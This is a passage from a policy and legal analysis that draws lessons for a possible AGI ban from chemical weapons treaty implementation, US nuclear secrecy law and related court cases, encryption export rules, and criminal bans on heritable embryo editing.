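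Supporters replied that the law had a gap and that the danger was urgent. Algeria accepted this but called the Council's action exceptional, and Brazil saw no need to put the whole text under Chapter VII, which made it binding. The sponsors revised the draft three times to win over doubters. They left the wording of the laws to each state, and Germany and the Philippines stressed that the resolution did not authorise enforcement against a state that failed to comply. Pakistan welcomed the added word "henceforth", which made clear that the rules were not retroactive, and nobody at the meeting mentioned Khan by name.

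The objection has some force, but it did not stop the Council from acting, and Resolution 1540 is now the best precedent for requiring every country at once to control private actors. The Council could act because its permanent members gave up very little. *Security Council Resolution 1540* (Datan, 2005) describes how the text narrowed until all five could agree on it. None of them wanted terrorists to have nerve gas, and the resolution did not cover their own weapons programmes. A resolution against AGI, by contrast, would target companies that the US and Chinese governments regard as national assets.

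### How many states passed the laws

Each year the OPCW checks its members' laws for a minimum that it calls the initial measures: definitions, controls on the listed chemicals, prohibitions, penalties, application to nationals abroad, a legal basis for regulations, and a National Authority. The OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) gives the latest figures, as of 31 July 2025.

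| What members have reported to the OPCW | 2013 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Some implementing legislation | 142 | 166 |
| Legislation covering all initial measures | 107 | 130 |
| No legislation, or no information | 47 | 27 |
| Criminal law that fully covers nationals abroad | 122 | 132 |
| Law that gives inspectors full access to plants | 95 | 118 |

Only two states completed their legislation in the last of those years. At that rate the remaining 63 would need about three decades.

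Members' criminal laws are more complete than the rest of their legislation, and 150 members report full penal sanctions for breaking the main ban. Every member except Somalia has named a National Authority. The gaps are mostly in poorer and smaller countries. Every member in Eastern Europe has complete laws, but only 25 of 52 in Africa do. Iceland's laws are also incomplete, which suggests that lack of money is not always the reason. All the countries with large chemical industries, including the United States, China, India, Japan and Germany, have complete legislation.

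To explain gaps in their legislation, governments told the OPCW that chemical weapons seemed a low priority beside other problems, that elections brought in ministers who had never heard of the treaty, and that officials changed jobs without leaving proper records. A few countries had nobody with the technical knowledge to draft a law. Of the 27 countries with no reported legislation, 25 had told the OPCW of a draft, but the Gambia, the Niger and Somalia had abandoned theirs and intended to start again.

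These figures probably make the members look better than they are, because the OPCW relies on what governments tell it. In 2025, 136 members replied to its request, including only nine of the 27 with no known law. Some reported less complete legislation than in earlier years, apparently because they had lost track of their own statutes. A count of statutes also does not show whether police and prosecutors use them.

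Resolution 1540 has similar problems and weaker institutions. UNODA's *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from the UN's disarmament office, reports that 157 states had named a contact point by March 2026 and that officials were updating the records of each country's laws for a review in 2027. At that point, the committee that oversees the resolution had no chair for 2026, and its group of experts had vacancies. The UK government's *The United Kingdom reiterates its call for all states to fully implement* (2025), from August of that year, says that some committee members had blocked the experts from attending outreach events. Six of the eleven ASEAN countries had export control laws. Malaysia, where Khan's supplier had made its centrifuge parts, passed its law in 2010, six years after the Council ordered every state to have one.

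The network's members received mild punishments, which would not have deterred a trafficker much. Pakistan kept Khan under house arrest until 2009 but never tried him. Switzerland convicted three engineers, Friedrich Tinner and his sons Urs and Marco, in 2012, after the Swiss government had destroyed many of the documents in the case. The sons had already spent longer in custody than their sentences required, and none of the three went back to prison.

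### The American statute and Mrs Bond

The United States ratified the chemical weapons treaty in April 1997, and Congress passed a strict implementing law in October 1998. The law makes it a crime for any person knowingly to develop, produce, acquire, possess or use a chemical weapon, or to threaten to use one. It covers American nationals anywhere in the world, as Article VII requires. Congress took its definition of a chemical weapon almost directly from the treaty, including the test of purpose.

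The maximum penalty is imprisonment for any term of years, and if someone dies, the court can impose a life sentence or the death penalty. The government can also seek a civil penalty of up to $100,000 for each violation. The penalties for obstructing inspections are far lighter. Under the 1998 act, knowingly refusing to let inspectors in carried up to a year in prison and a civil fine of up to $25,000. That gap gives a guilty company a reason to keep the inspectors out. The president may also refuse an inspection on national security grounds, and other countries could cite this exception to refuse inspections themselves.

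The most famous defendant under this law was Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania who discovered that her husband had fathered a child with her friend Myrlinda Haynes. Bond stole an arsenic compound from the chemical company where she worked, bought another toxic chemical online, and over several months spread them on Haynes's car door, letterbox and doorknob. Haynes noticed the powder nearly every time and suffered only a burn on her thumb. The local police did little, but federal postal inspectors filmed Bond, and prosecutors charged her with using a chemical weapon. She pleaded guilty, kept her right to appeal, and received six years in prison.

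The prosecutors had a good case on the wording of the statute, since the chemicals were toxic and revenge is not a peaceful purpose. But in *Bond v. United States* (2014) the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for six of the nine justices that the American constitution leaves ordinary local crime to the states, and that a court should not read a federal statute as covering such crime unless Congress has said so clearly. An ordinary speaker would not call what Bond did chemical warfare, and Pennsylvania had its own laws against assault. Roberts also noted that members are to implement the treaty in accordance with their own constitutional processes.

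The other three justices, Antonin Scalia, Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, thought the statute plainly covered Bond and that Congress had no power to go so far. The majority avoided that question and so left in place *Missouri v. Holland*, a 1920 decision under which Congress can pass laws to carry out a treaty even where it would otherwise lack the power.

Prosecutors could still use the statute after the decision. A federal court later sentenced a Missouri man, Jason Siesser, to 12 years in prison for trying to buy a chemical on the dark web that could have killed hundreds of people. But *Bond* shows the risk of turning a broadly worded treaty into an equally broad crime with a very heavy sentence. Prosecutors may use such a law on cases its drafters never imagined, and judges may respond by narrowing it in ways that are hard to predict.

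Federalism itself would be a smaller obstacle for an AI law. In Bond's case the government had stopped arguing that Congress's power over interstate commerce supported the statute, and putting poison on a doorknob has little to do with commerce. Training a frontier model is plainly commerce, since the developer buys chips from other states and countries and sells the result worldwide. A statute aimed at large training runs should therefore survive this kind of challenge, though one that applied to a student's experiment on a laptop would be harder to defend.

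### An AI treaty on the same pattern

Diplomats could copy most of Article VII into an AI treaty. Scher and colleagues modelled their 2025 draft agreement on treaties like the Chemical Weapons Convention. The rule on nationals abroad would be particularly useful, because a few hundred skilled researchers matter a great deal in AI and can work almost anywhere. The drafters should extend it to companies and their foreign subsidiaries, which Article VII does not cover.

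Delays in passing national laws would at first do less harm than one might infer from the OPCW's figures, because the most capable developers and their chips are in a few countries. But a state without such a law could attract companies that wanted to leave those countries. The chemical weapons treaty deals with non-members partly by barring members from trading Schedule 2 chemicals with them. An AI treaty could likewise bar members from trading advanced chips with non-members.

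AI companies would be much harder to win over than chemical companies were. The main American chemical manufacturers' association lobbied for the convention because its members were not selling nerve gas and did not want to lose foreign customers. An AGI ban would stop companies that are openly trying to build AGI from making the product they most want to make. They would oppose the treaty in national legislatures, and then look for gaps in any statute that passed.

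An AGI treaty's prohibitions would also be harder to define. Sarin is a particular molecule, so a laboratory can identify it in a sample decades after the chemical weapons treaty named it. There is no comparable test for whether a computer file is an AGI. A ban based on purpose would not help much, because a company could build a dangerous AGI while sincerely intending it to cure diseases.

A limit on training compute is the closest thing AI has to the chemical weapons treaty's Schedules, which list controlled chemicals, but it would need frequent revision as algorithms improved. The chemical treaty sets a discouraging precedent. After the Salisbury attack, members added Novichok agents to Schedule 1, and the change took effect for all of them in June 2020. Five years later, only 82 of the 193 members were known to have put it into national law. Some members' laws refer directly to the treaty's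 list, so changes to the list apply without a new vote. An AI treaty should require members to write their statutes that way, but a company could then be breaking the law because a foreign committee had lowered the limit, and courts in some countries might not accept that.

The exemption for small laboratories would work badly for AI. A hundred grams of nerve agent is a limited danger, but small experiments can produce better algorithms. If an AI treaty exempted such experiments, much of the research its supporters want to stop would stay legal. If it covered them, inspectors would have to watch universities and homes as well as data centres. In this respect AI is closer to biology, where one small laboratory can do great harm and governments have never agreed on inspections.

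Physical goods also gave the authorities a second chance to stop Khan's network. Some of the blueprints it dealt in were computer files that anyone could copy, but Libya still needed thousands of precisely made parts, which had to travel by ship. Someone who steals an AI model or learns a secret training method also needs hardware, but the chips are ordinary commercial products that may already be in a data centre. Customs officers cannot intercept an idea in an email, so a government that wanted to stop it spreading would have to control what researchers tell each other and publish. In the United States, the constitutional protection of free speech limits such controls.

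## American nuclear secrecy law: controlling private research and publication

The Atomic Energy Act has restricted what private people may say about nuclear science since 1946. A physicist who works out how a hydrogen bomb functions, without ever seeing a secret document, may commit a crime by explaining it to someone else. The Act is the closest precedent for a law restricting what AI researchers may find out and publish.

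The nuclear rules have worked fairly well, but mainly because nobody can make a bomb without plutonium or enriched uranium. The government has sued a publisher under them only once, and it dropped that case before an appeals court could rule. A limit on AI training runs would probably survive a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment, but a ban on publishing AI algorithms probably would not, unless the danger became much clearer than it is now.

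### Secrecy from the moment of discovery

Physicists began censoring themselves before the government asked them to. In February 1939, soon after the discovery of nuclear fission, Leo Szilard, a Hungarian émigré at Columbia University, urged colleagues not to publish work that might help Germany build a bomb. His first attempt failed, partly because he could not reach an agreement with the leading French group. From 1940 American scientists withheld important papers, and journals promised to print them later under their original dates so that the scientists would keep the credit. *Security Classification of Information*, Quist's history of American secrecy rules, describes a withheld paper showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists had measured graphite wrongly, so they relied on heavy water and never obtained enough of it.

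After the war Senator Brien McMahon drafted a bill that left basic nuclear science free and restricted only the related technical information. Congress found it hard to draw a line between the two, and in early 1946 news of Soviet spying made members more cautious. The final Act restricted nearly all nuclear information under a category called Restricted Data, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material to generate power. A legislature that tried to separate AGI research from ordinary machine learning would have the same difficulty drawing a line.

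Information normally becomes secret only when an official classifies it. Restricted Data is "born secret", or "born classified", meaning that the restrictions apply from the moment someone creates it, even if that person works alone and has no connection with the government. The Act does not forbid private people to generate Restricted Data, but they may not communicate it to anyone without authorisation. Quist notes that someone without a security clearance could even create Restricted Data and then have no right to possess it.

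Officials have mostly enforced these controls by asking people to comply. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of nuclear matters, asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine deleted several sentences and destroyed 3,000 printed copies. In the 1960s the Commission asked four companies to stop private research on enriching uranium with gas centrifuges, and all four complied. According to Secrecy News, a newsletter on government secrecy, under a 1972 notice "any person" working on isotope separation was to inform the Commission once a process had worked, so that it could advise on classification. Officials still occasionally use their power to restrict privately generated information. In 2001 the energy secretary personally declared that such information about SILEX, a way of enriching uranium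 with lasers, was Restricted Data.

Congress replaced the Act in 1954 because it wanted private companies to build nuclear power stations. Nuclear information was still born secret, but officials could now release it if publication posed no "undue risk", which was an easier test than the old one. From 1955 companies could apply for permits to see Restricted Data useful for civilian purposes, and they could run reactors under licence. This gave industry a reason to cooperate, since a company that broke the rules could lose its access and its business. An AI regime that licensed some restricted research could use the same incentive, but a complete ban on AGI would have much less to offer companies.

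### The penalties

The penalties depend heavily on what a person did and why. Section 2274 of title 42 of the U.S. Code, *Communication of Restricted Data*, covers disclosure, and section 2272, *Violation of specific sections*, punishes unlawful work on weapons and unlicensed plants.

| Offence | Sections | Maximum prison term | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosing Restricted Data, intending to injure the United States or help a foreign nation | 2274(a) | Life | $100,000 |
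| Disclosing it with reason to believe that someone will use it in that way | 2274(b) | 10 years | $50,000 |
| Acquiring it with that intent | 2275 | Life | $100,000 |
| Disclosure by an official, contractor or licensee to an unauthorised person | 2277 | None | $12,500 |
| Wilfully running a reactor or enrichment plant without a licence | 2131, 2272(a) | 10 years, or life with hostile intent | $10,000, or $20,000 with hostile intent |
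| Knowingly helping to develop, make or possess an atomic weapon | 2122, 2272(b) | Life, with a minimum of 25 years | $2 million |

Any comparison of a proposed 20-year sentence for AI work with nuclear penalties needs to specify the nuclear offence, because 20 years is twice the maximum for disclosure without hostile intent but less than the minimum for helping to build a bomb.

Until December 2004, anyone who privately made an atomic bomb without hostile intent faced at most ten years in prison. Congress then introduced the 25-year minimum, ten months after Khan's confession. It also extended the ban to anyone, "inside or outside of the United States", who knowingly participates in developing an atomic weapon, although the U.S. Code still requires some connection with the country, such as an American offender or victim.

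Prosecutors do use the disclosure offence against spies. In 2022 a judge sentenced Jonathan Toebbe, a Navy engineer who had tried to sell submarine reactor designs to a foreign government, to more than 19 years in prison. The offence is much harder to use against a scientist who publishes for credit or out of principle, as the government found in 1979.

### The hydrogen bomb article

Howard Morland, a freelance writer with no security clearance, wrote an article for a small left-wing magazine, *The Progressive*, explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. He relied on interviews and public sources, and wanted to show that official secrecy was futile and hindered public debate. In February 1979 the magazine asked the Department of Energy to check the technical details in a copy of the article. The department replied that much of the article was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite it. The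 editors refused, and the government sued.

The lawsuit asked for a prior restraint, a court order that forbids speech before it occurs. American courts presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Two of the justices would have allowed a restraint only if publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm.

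Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin thought the hydrogen bomb article met this test. He reasoned in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979) that wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but that this error could be corrected later, whereas wrongly allowing it might help bring about a nuclear war that nobody could undo. He therefore ordered the magazine not to publish the technical passages. Bethe, whose own article the Commission had cut in 1950, gave evidence for the government.

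A government lawyer defending secrecy for AI research would borrow this reasoning, since human extinction is even less reversible than a nuclear war. But Warren was dealing with a weapon that everyone agreed would work. He also admitted that the article would not let anybody build a hydrogen bomb in a basement, and thought it might help a medium-sized country to build one sooner. In treating that as enough, he read "direct" and "immediate" broadly, and another judge could easily disagree.

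The magazine soon found that the government had already released the secret by mistake. Two classified reports had been on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library for several years, and both sides agreed that one of them contained all three key ideas. In June Warren refused to lift his order, holding in a second opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* that the mistake had not put the reports in the public domain. In September another Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, an amateur researcher, with much the same information. The government then dropped the case, and the article appeared that November, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*.

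By dropping the case, the government avoided a ruling from the appeals court. Warren had found the Act constitutional as applied to the magazine, but his decision does not bind other courts, and no higher court has decided whether Congress may make a private person's own ideas secret. In a brief quoted by the New York Law Journal, the government had argued that Morland's original work could be Restricted Data because Congress wanted time to assess new information before it spread. That is a sensible reason for a short delay but a poor one for permanently banning ideas that other people can work out. The lawsuit itself encouraged journalists to try to work them out.

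### Encryption code as speech

In the 1990s the government tried to control encryption software in a similar way. Officials feared that strong encryption would stop them from reading foreign messages, so they treated it as a munition and required a licence to export it. Putting a program on the internet could count as exporting it. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had invented an encryption method called Snuffle and asked whether he could publish it. The State Department told him he needed a licence for his source code (the version of a program that people write and read) and, at first, for his academic paper too. He sued in 1995.

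Bernstein won *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999) by two votes to one in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, much as economists use graphs. The government objected that code also makes a computer do things, but the majority replied that the First Amendment still protects speech that has a practical function.

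The majority did not forbid every kind of licensing. It rejected the export rules because officials had unlimited discretion, an application could wait indefinitely once it reached the president, and applicants could not challenge a refusal in court. Under a 1965 Supreme Court decision on film censorship, a licensing scheme for speech needs short, fixed deadlines and quick judicial review, and the censor must go to court and prove its case. The dissenting judge, Thomas Nelson, thought that exporting encryption code was mainly conduct, because nearly everyone who wanted the code meant to use it rather than discuss it.

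This case also ended without a final ruling. The Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear it before a larger panel and withdrew the 1999 opinion, which then no longer counted as precedent. The government then loosened its rules on open-source encryption, and the case returned to the lower court (Brausch, *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, 2016). *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (Bernstein, 2003) reports that a government lawyer promised not to enforce several of the remaining rules, and the judge dismissed the case without deciding whether they were constitutional. Another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code, and that decision stands.

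A ban on publishing AI algorithms would be harder to defend than the encryption rules. The government could call Snuffle a working tool, but an AI paper may contain only equations and descriptions of experiments. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) proposes letting the government classify dangerous AI research, using the Atomic Energy Act as a model. But it concludes that such a scheme would be a classic prior restraint, which the government could justify only by proving a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. Most papers would fall far short of that standard. A method that makes training a few per cent cheaper, for example, is harmless by itself and becomes dangerous only in combination with many others.

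Congress could instead punish researchers after they publish, as section 2274 does. That would avoid the presumption against prior restraints, but judges would still look closely at a crime defined by the content of a scientific paper.

### Publishing a method and running a training job

Courts would treat a limit on training runs much more leniently. The Bernstein majority contrasted the encryption rules with a law requiring building permits. A newspaper may need a permit to build a printing plant, but the law applies to everyone who builds, so officials have little chance to use it for censorship. A cap on training compute is like that law because it applies regardless of what the finished model will write.

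Bartholdi (2026) argues in *AI + 1A*, a paper published by the advocacy group TechFreedom, that the First Amendment also protects a company's choice of training data, the objectives it sets for a model and the guardrails it adds, because these resemble an editor's decisions. If the courts agreed, a regulator could not easily refuse a licence on these grounds. A plain cap on compute should be safer from challenge because it leaves those choices to the company.

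Releasing a model falls somewhere between publishing a paper and running a machine. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects algorithms but not weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. They draw on the distinction between source code and machine code, which only computers use. No court has settled the question, but the distinction is plausible because people don't read weights to learn what a developer thinks.

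Nuclear secrecy law may already restrict the release of some AI models. Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI "Born Secret"?* that a model which explains how to build a nuclear weapon may be communicating Restricted Data, even if it pieced the answer together from public sources. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can filter the answers. If it releases the weights, others can remove the filters, so the weights might be born secret. But the law covers only nuclear information, so Congress would have to pass a new statute to restrict AI research in general.

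The weapons offence in section 2122 is a better template for that statute than the secrecy rules. It punishes people who knowingly take part in developing a bomb, whether or not they publish anything. Congress could make it a crime to knowingly take part in a prohibited training project, which would cover both the researcher who designed the project's algorithms and the engineer who ran the chips. The offence would not cover a professor who published a better algorithm without working for any such project, and a company abroad could still use the paper.

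### Why the nuclear regime held

Secrecy alone did not keep nuclear weapons rare. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, with help from spies in the American programme. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, an undergraduate at Princeton, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public information. He concluded that governments should guard plutonium better. Nine countries now have nuclear weapons, but Mark and Scher note that there have been no widely publicised reports of a private group having one. The best explanation is that even a group with a good design needs fissile material, which takes a large industrial plant to produce.

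Advanced chips give governments a similar but weaker form of control. Scher and colleagues point out that a Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and a Dutch company, ASML, makes all the lithography machines needed to produce them. But companies already own huge numbers of chips, and better algorithms keep reducing the number they need, whereas bomb designers can reduce the plutonium they need only so far. Secrecy about methods therefore matters more for AI than it did for bombs, but the First Amendment makes it harder to impose.

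The American government also employed or funded most of the early nuclear scientists. Many had worked on the Manhattan Project, which Quist thinks made peacetime secrecy seem less strange to them than it would have before the war. Their jobs required clearances, which the government could withdraw. The United States later helped to pay former Soviet weapons scientists so that they would not sell their skills elsewhere. Most AI researchers work for private companies, which can outbid the government for them. These companies already keep valuable methods from their rivals without a law requiring it, but they do so to win the race to AGI and would have no commercial reason to stop the research itself.

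Nuclear weapons work also required rare skills. Warren wrote that a country needed a group of imaginative scientists and technicians as well as heavy industry. Relatively few people have led the training of a frontier model, and a government could plausibly keep track of them. Far more people can do small-scale research on algorithms, and AI systems already write much of the code at some large technology companies. A secrecy law written for a few hundred experts would not cover most of the people who can do this small-scale research.

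Secrecy can also make dangerous work less safe. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, let each person know only what their job required. Quist reports that this caused a significant delay at least once and allegedly almost led to an accidental nuclear chain reaction at the Oak Ridge uranium plant. If a government classified AI research, outside scientists would find it harder to spot flaws in a company's safety measures. The government would therefore need to give some independent experts clearance to inspect them.

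## Human embryo editing: prison terms for forbidden research

Gene-editing methods are public and the tools are cheap, so governments cannot control them through secrecy. Many countries instead threaten prison for using them to make a baby whose altered genes its own children could inherit. In 2019 a Chinese court imprisoned the biophysicist He Jiankui for doing this. No other case has come to light, so the bans seem to have worked well, though few people had a strong reason to break them. He Jiankui also wanted the world to know what he had done. A company trying to build an AGI would have far more to gain and could keep the result secret.

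### The experiment in Shenzhen

CRISPR, the most widely used editing tool, lets a laboratory cut DNA at a chosen place. Doctors use it lawfully on cells that patients do not pass on to their children, for example to treat sickle cell disease. Heritable editing means altering an embryo, egg or sperm and then using it to start a pregnancy.

He Jiankui was an associate professor at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen. According to *Three sentenced in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019), a report by the state news agency Xinhua, his team forged an ethics certificate and recruited eight couples in which the man had HIV. They tried to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. Two of the women had three children between them, including twin girls born in the autumn of 2018. The babies would have benefited little from the edit, because the team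 had already washed the virus out of the sperm.

He Jiankui raised the money himself to escape oversight, and sent other people to take medical tests in the parents' place. The doctors who implanted the embryos did not know about the editing. Several American scientists knew of his plans and some urged him to stop, but none is known to have alerted the authorities. That is a discouraging precedent for the AI treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, which would rely on whistleblowers to reveal forbidden research.

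The journalist Antonio Regalado exposed the experiment on 25 November 2018, when he reported in *MIT Technology Review* on documents that the team had posted on China's public registry of clinical trials. He Jiankui then announced the births in a YouTube video, and three days later he presented the work at a scientific summit in Hong Kong. He had already hired a public relations firm, and had meant to keep the experiment secret only until the babies were born.

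### Finding a crime to charge

Chinese rules clearly forbade the experiment but set only light penalties. The Library of Congress' *On Gene Edited Babies* (2018) describes the rules in force at the time. Ethics guidelines from 2003 let scientists edit embryos in the laboratory for up to 14 days and prohibited implanting them, but contained no penalties. A 2001 regulation on fertility treatment allowed fines of up to 30,000 yuan (about $4,300) for institutions and administrative punishment for the people responsible. The criminal code did not mention gene-edited babies.

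Prosecutors therefore charged He Jiankui and two colleagues with illegal medical practice, an offence meant for people who treat patients without a doctor's qualifications. All three pleaded guilty. On 30 December 2019 the court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan (about $430,000), a hundred times the maximum under the fertility regulation. Zhang Renli received two years and Qin Jinzhou a suspended 18-month sentence. An unpublished manuscript on the experiment listed ten authors, but at the time of the verdict only these three had faced penalties, according to Scientific American's *What CRISPR-Baby Prison Sentences Mean for Research*.

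The court said the three had acted for "personal fame and gain". It also found that He Jiankui had seen commercial possibilities in the technology and had worked on it since 2016, according to China Daily's *He Jiankui gets 3 years for illegal human embryo gene-editing* (2019). In August 2018 he discussed a company for "genetic medical tourism" that would serve rich clients in China or Thailand.

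The charge applied only because none of the three was a qualified doctor. A licensed fertility specialist who did the same thing might have escaped it. Julian Hitchcock, a British lawyer who specialises in genome editing, told Chemistry World that it had been unclear which law, if any, He Jiankui had broken, and that the verdict implied wide discretion for a court that was hardly independent of the government. A court that applied the law more strictly might have had to let him go. Legislators who want to punish AGI research should therefore define the crime before anyone commits it.

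China closed the gap a year later with an amendment to its criminal code, in force since 1 March 2021. The amendment makes it a crime to implant an edited or cloned human embryo in a person or an animal, but does not cover laboratory work. China Daily gives the maximum sentence as seven years in prison. The longer terms are for especially serious cases, and an ordinary offender still faces at most three years, the sentence He Jiankui received. The new law's main advantage is that prosecutors no longer have to prove that the defendant lacked a medical licence.

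### After prison

The health ministry also banned the three researchers for life from working in reproductive medicine, and the science ministry barred them from applying for research funds. He Jiankui's university had already dismissed him. Wei Wensheng, a gene-editing researcher at Peking University, told *Nature*, in the article that Scientific American reprinted, that He Jiankui was unlikely to work as a researcher at a Chinese institution again.

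That prediction held for less than four years. He Jiankui left prison in April 2022 and announced a laboratory in Beijing that November to develop gene therapy for a muscle-wasting disease. In 2023 Hong Kong granted him a visa but quickly cancelled it, saying it suspected false statements in his application. A private college in Wuhan then made him director of a new institute of genetic medicine. He also proposed editing embryos to protect against Alzheimer's disease, though without starting any pregnancies. By 2025 he was promoting his work in English on X.

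None of this clearly broke the ban on reproductive medicine, and there is no report that he has created more gene-edited babies. But the punishment did not keep him out of the field for long, and his notoriety may have helped him find backers. AI researchers would probably find it even easier to return, because their skills are in greater demand.

### Prison terms and budget clauses

Most governments that have a policy on heritable editing forbid it. The Center for Genetics and Society's *New research shows that heritable genome editing is prohibited in most countries* summarises a 2020 survey of 106 countries by Françoise Baylis, Marcy Darnovsky and two colleagues. The survey found that 70 countries prohibited heritable editing outright, five prohibited it with possible exceptions, and none explicitly permitted it. The rest had no clear position. The Center, which is Darnovsky's organisation,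 campaigns for restrictions, but the survey quotes the laws it relies on.

Those quotations, from *Supplementary Appendix Tables SA1-SA6* of Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues (2020), show that punishments vary widely. The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990* sets the British maximum.

| Country | Conduct covered | Maximum prison term |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | Editing germ cells or embryos, or using them for a pregnancy | 3 years |
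| Germany | Editing germline cells, or using altered ones for fertilisation | 5 years |
| China (since 2021) | Implanting an edited embryo | 7 years |
| United Kingdom | Placing an edited embryo in a woman | 10 years |
| Greece | Modifying the genome of eggs, sperm or fertilised eggs | 15 years |
| United States | No specific crime | None specific to editing |

Swiss, German and Greek law forbids editing embryos even in the laboratory, while the Chinese offence covers only implantation. British law lets scientists edit embryos for research with a licence and makes it a crime to work on embryos without one. In Australia, altering a cell's genome in a heritable way is a crime only if the person intended the change to be heritable. This test would be awkward to copy for AI, because a company could build an AGI while intending to build something weaker.

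Some of these states had also agreed by treaty to ban heritable editing. The Oviedo Convention, a 1997 European treaty on medicine and human rights, forbids any attempt to change the genome of a person's descendants. It requires "appropriate sanctions" but, like the chemical weapons treaty, lets each member choose the punishment. Baylis and colleagues list 29 countries as members, including France, Greece and Switzerland. Britain and Germany never joined but have their own criminal bans.

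The United States restricts human embryo editing through rules on research funding and drug approval. Congress forbids federal funding for research that creates or destroys human embryos. Since late 2015 it has also used the annual budget of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve clinical trials of new treatments, to bar the agency from acknowledging any application that involves a heritable genetic change. The law treats such applications as never received, so a clinic that went ahead anyway would be running an unapproved trial, which is illegal under ordinary drug law. Privately funded laboratory research remains lawful in most states.

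This method would work badly for AI. Frontier developers do not depend on federal research grants. Refusing to read applications blocks a project only if the law already requires permission to start, so Congress would first have to create a licence for training runs.

### Why so few people broke the bans

Eight years after the twins' birth, no other scientist is known to have made an edited baby. Chinese researchers partly credited the court. Wei called the sentences "definitely a deterrent to similar misconduct in China". Lu You, an oncologist who had run the first human trial of CRISPR, said the case would alert any newcomer to the consequences of violations. The Conversation's *Prison sentence for creator of first CRISPR babies reignites ethical debate* reports that other scientists wanted a harsher sentence.

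The length of the prison term does not seem to have mattered much. There have been no known violations in Switzerland, where the maximum is three years, in Greece, where it is fifteen, or in the United States, which has no specific crime. The one known violation happened in a country whose guidelines carried no penalty, but one case is not enough to show that a penalty would have prevented it.

Professional norms probably deterred embryo editing as much as the law did. Scientists at an international summit in 2015 agreed that it was too early for edited babies, and 122 Chinese scientists condemned He Jiankui's work the day after the news broke. Someone who ignored this consensus could expect to lose their job, grants and the chance to publish. An embryologist also needs a licensed clinic. The Russian scientist Denis Rebrikov said openly that he wanted to edit embryos to prevent inherited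 deafness, but according to *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025), he has not done so because the Russian authorities have not approved it.

The AI field has no comparable consensus against building AGI. Many leading researchers work openly towards AGI, and their colleagues admire them for it. A prison term for AGI research would have to deter people without much help from professional disapproval, at least at first.

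People also had little reason to break the rules on embryo editing. Editing was unreliable, and the twins seem to have had a mixture of edited and unedited cells. Most couples who fear passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos tested and use a healthy one. The business prospects were distant and fairly small.

Detection was also unusually likely. A scientist who edits an embryo for fame has to announce it, and a laboratory can find the altered DNA in the living child years later. Even so, the authorities learned of the experiment only after it had succeeded, when they could no longer protect the children. A similar delay in discovering an uncontrollable AGI would leave no time to protect anyone.

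The British and Chinese bans were easier to accept because they drew the line at implantation, which let scientists keep studying embryos that would never become people. Scientists have continued that research, and Tangermann (2026) reports in *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* that researchers have edited human embryos at the single-cell stage. They used base editing, a newer technique that is often better than earlier CRISPR methods, according to The Irish Times' *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions* (2026). So the bans delayed edited babies without stopping the research that would make them practical. An AI law that allowed research and banned only release would have the same weakness.

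Lawful research in China does not seem to have suffered much either. Wei feared that the scandal would make it harder to get approval for trials on adult cells, though he knew of no such case. Zou and colleagues count more than 20 registered CRISPR trials in mainland China by 2023.

### Mitochondrial donation: what the American method cost

Mitochondria are the parts of a cell that produce most of its energy. They carry a little DNA of their own, which children inherit from their mothers, and faults in it can cause fatal disease. In mitochondrial donation, doctors move the parents' nuclear DNA into a donor's egg that has healthy mitochondria. The child is genetically related to both parents and also carries a small amount of the donor's DNA, which a daughter can pass on to her own children.

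British law would have classed such an embryo as forbidden, but Parliament made an exception in 2015, after several years of scientific review and public consultation. The exception applies only if the fertility regulator decides, for each named woman, that her embryos may have faulty mitochondria and that a child would run a significant risk of serious disease. The regulator licensed a clinic in Newcastle in 2017.

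The Newcastle doctors published their results in July 2025. They had attempted the treatment with 22 women. Seven had given birth to eight babies, including twins, and an eighth woman was pregnant. All the babies were developing normally, and tests found either no faulty mitochondrial DNA or levels unlikely to cause disease. The doctors are still following the children in case the levels rise.

American doctors could not attempt this at home because the budget clause covers any "heritable genetic modification". It blocked mitochondrial donation along with gene editing, although the two carry different risks. Newcastle researchers estimated in 2015 that women at risk of passing on these diseases have about 150 births a year in Britain and nearly 800 in the United States. If American clinics had matched the British rate in proportion to need, they might have delivered about forty babies by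 mid-2025, a small number but a severe loss for each family affected. This estimate is rough, and some of the women could have used donated eggs instead.

Britain could make its exception because it had a regulator able to judge individual cases. The American clause prevents the FDA from considering any application, however strong. A ban on AGI research with no way to apply for an exception would have the same fault. But an exception for AI would be riskier, since one mistaken approval could harm everyone rather than one family.

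### Moving to a permissive country

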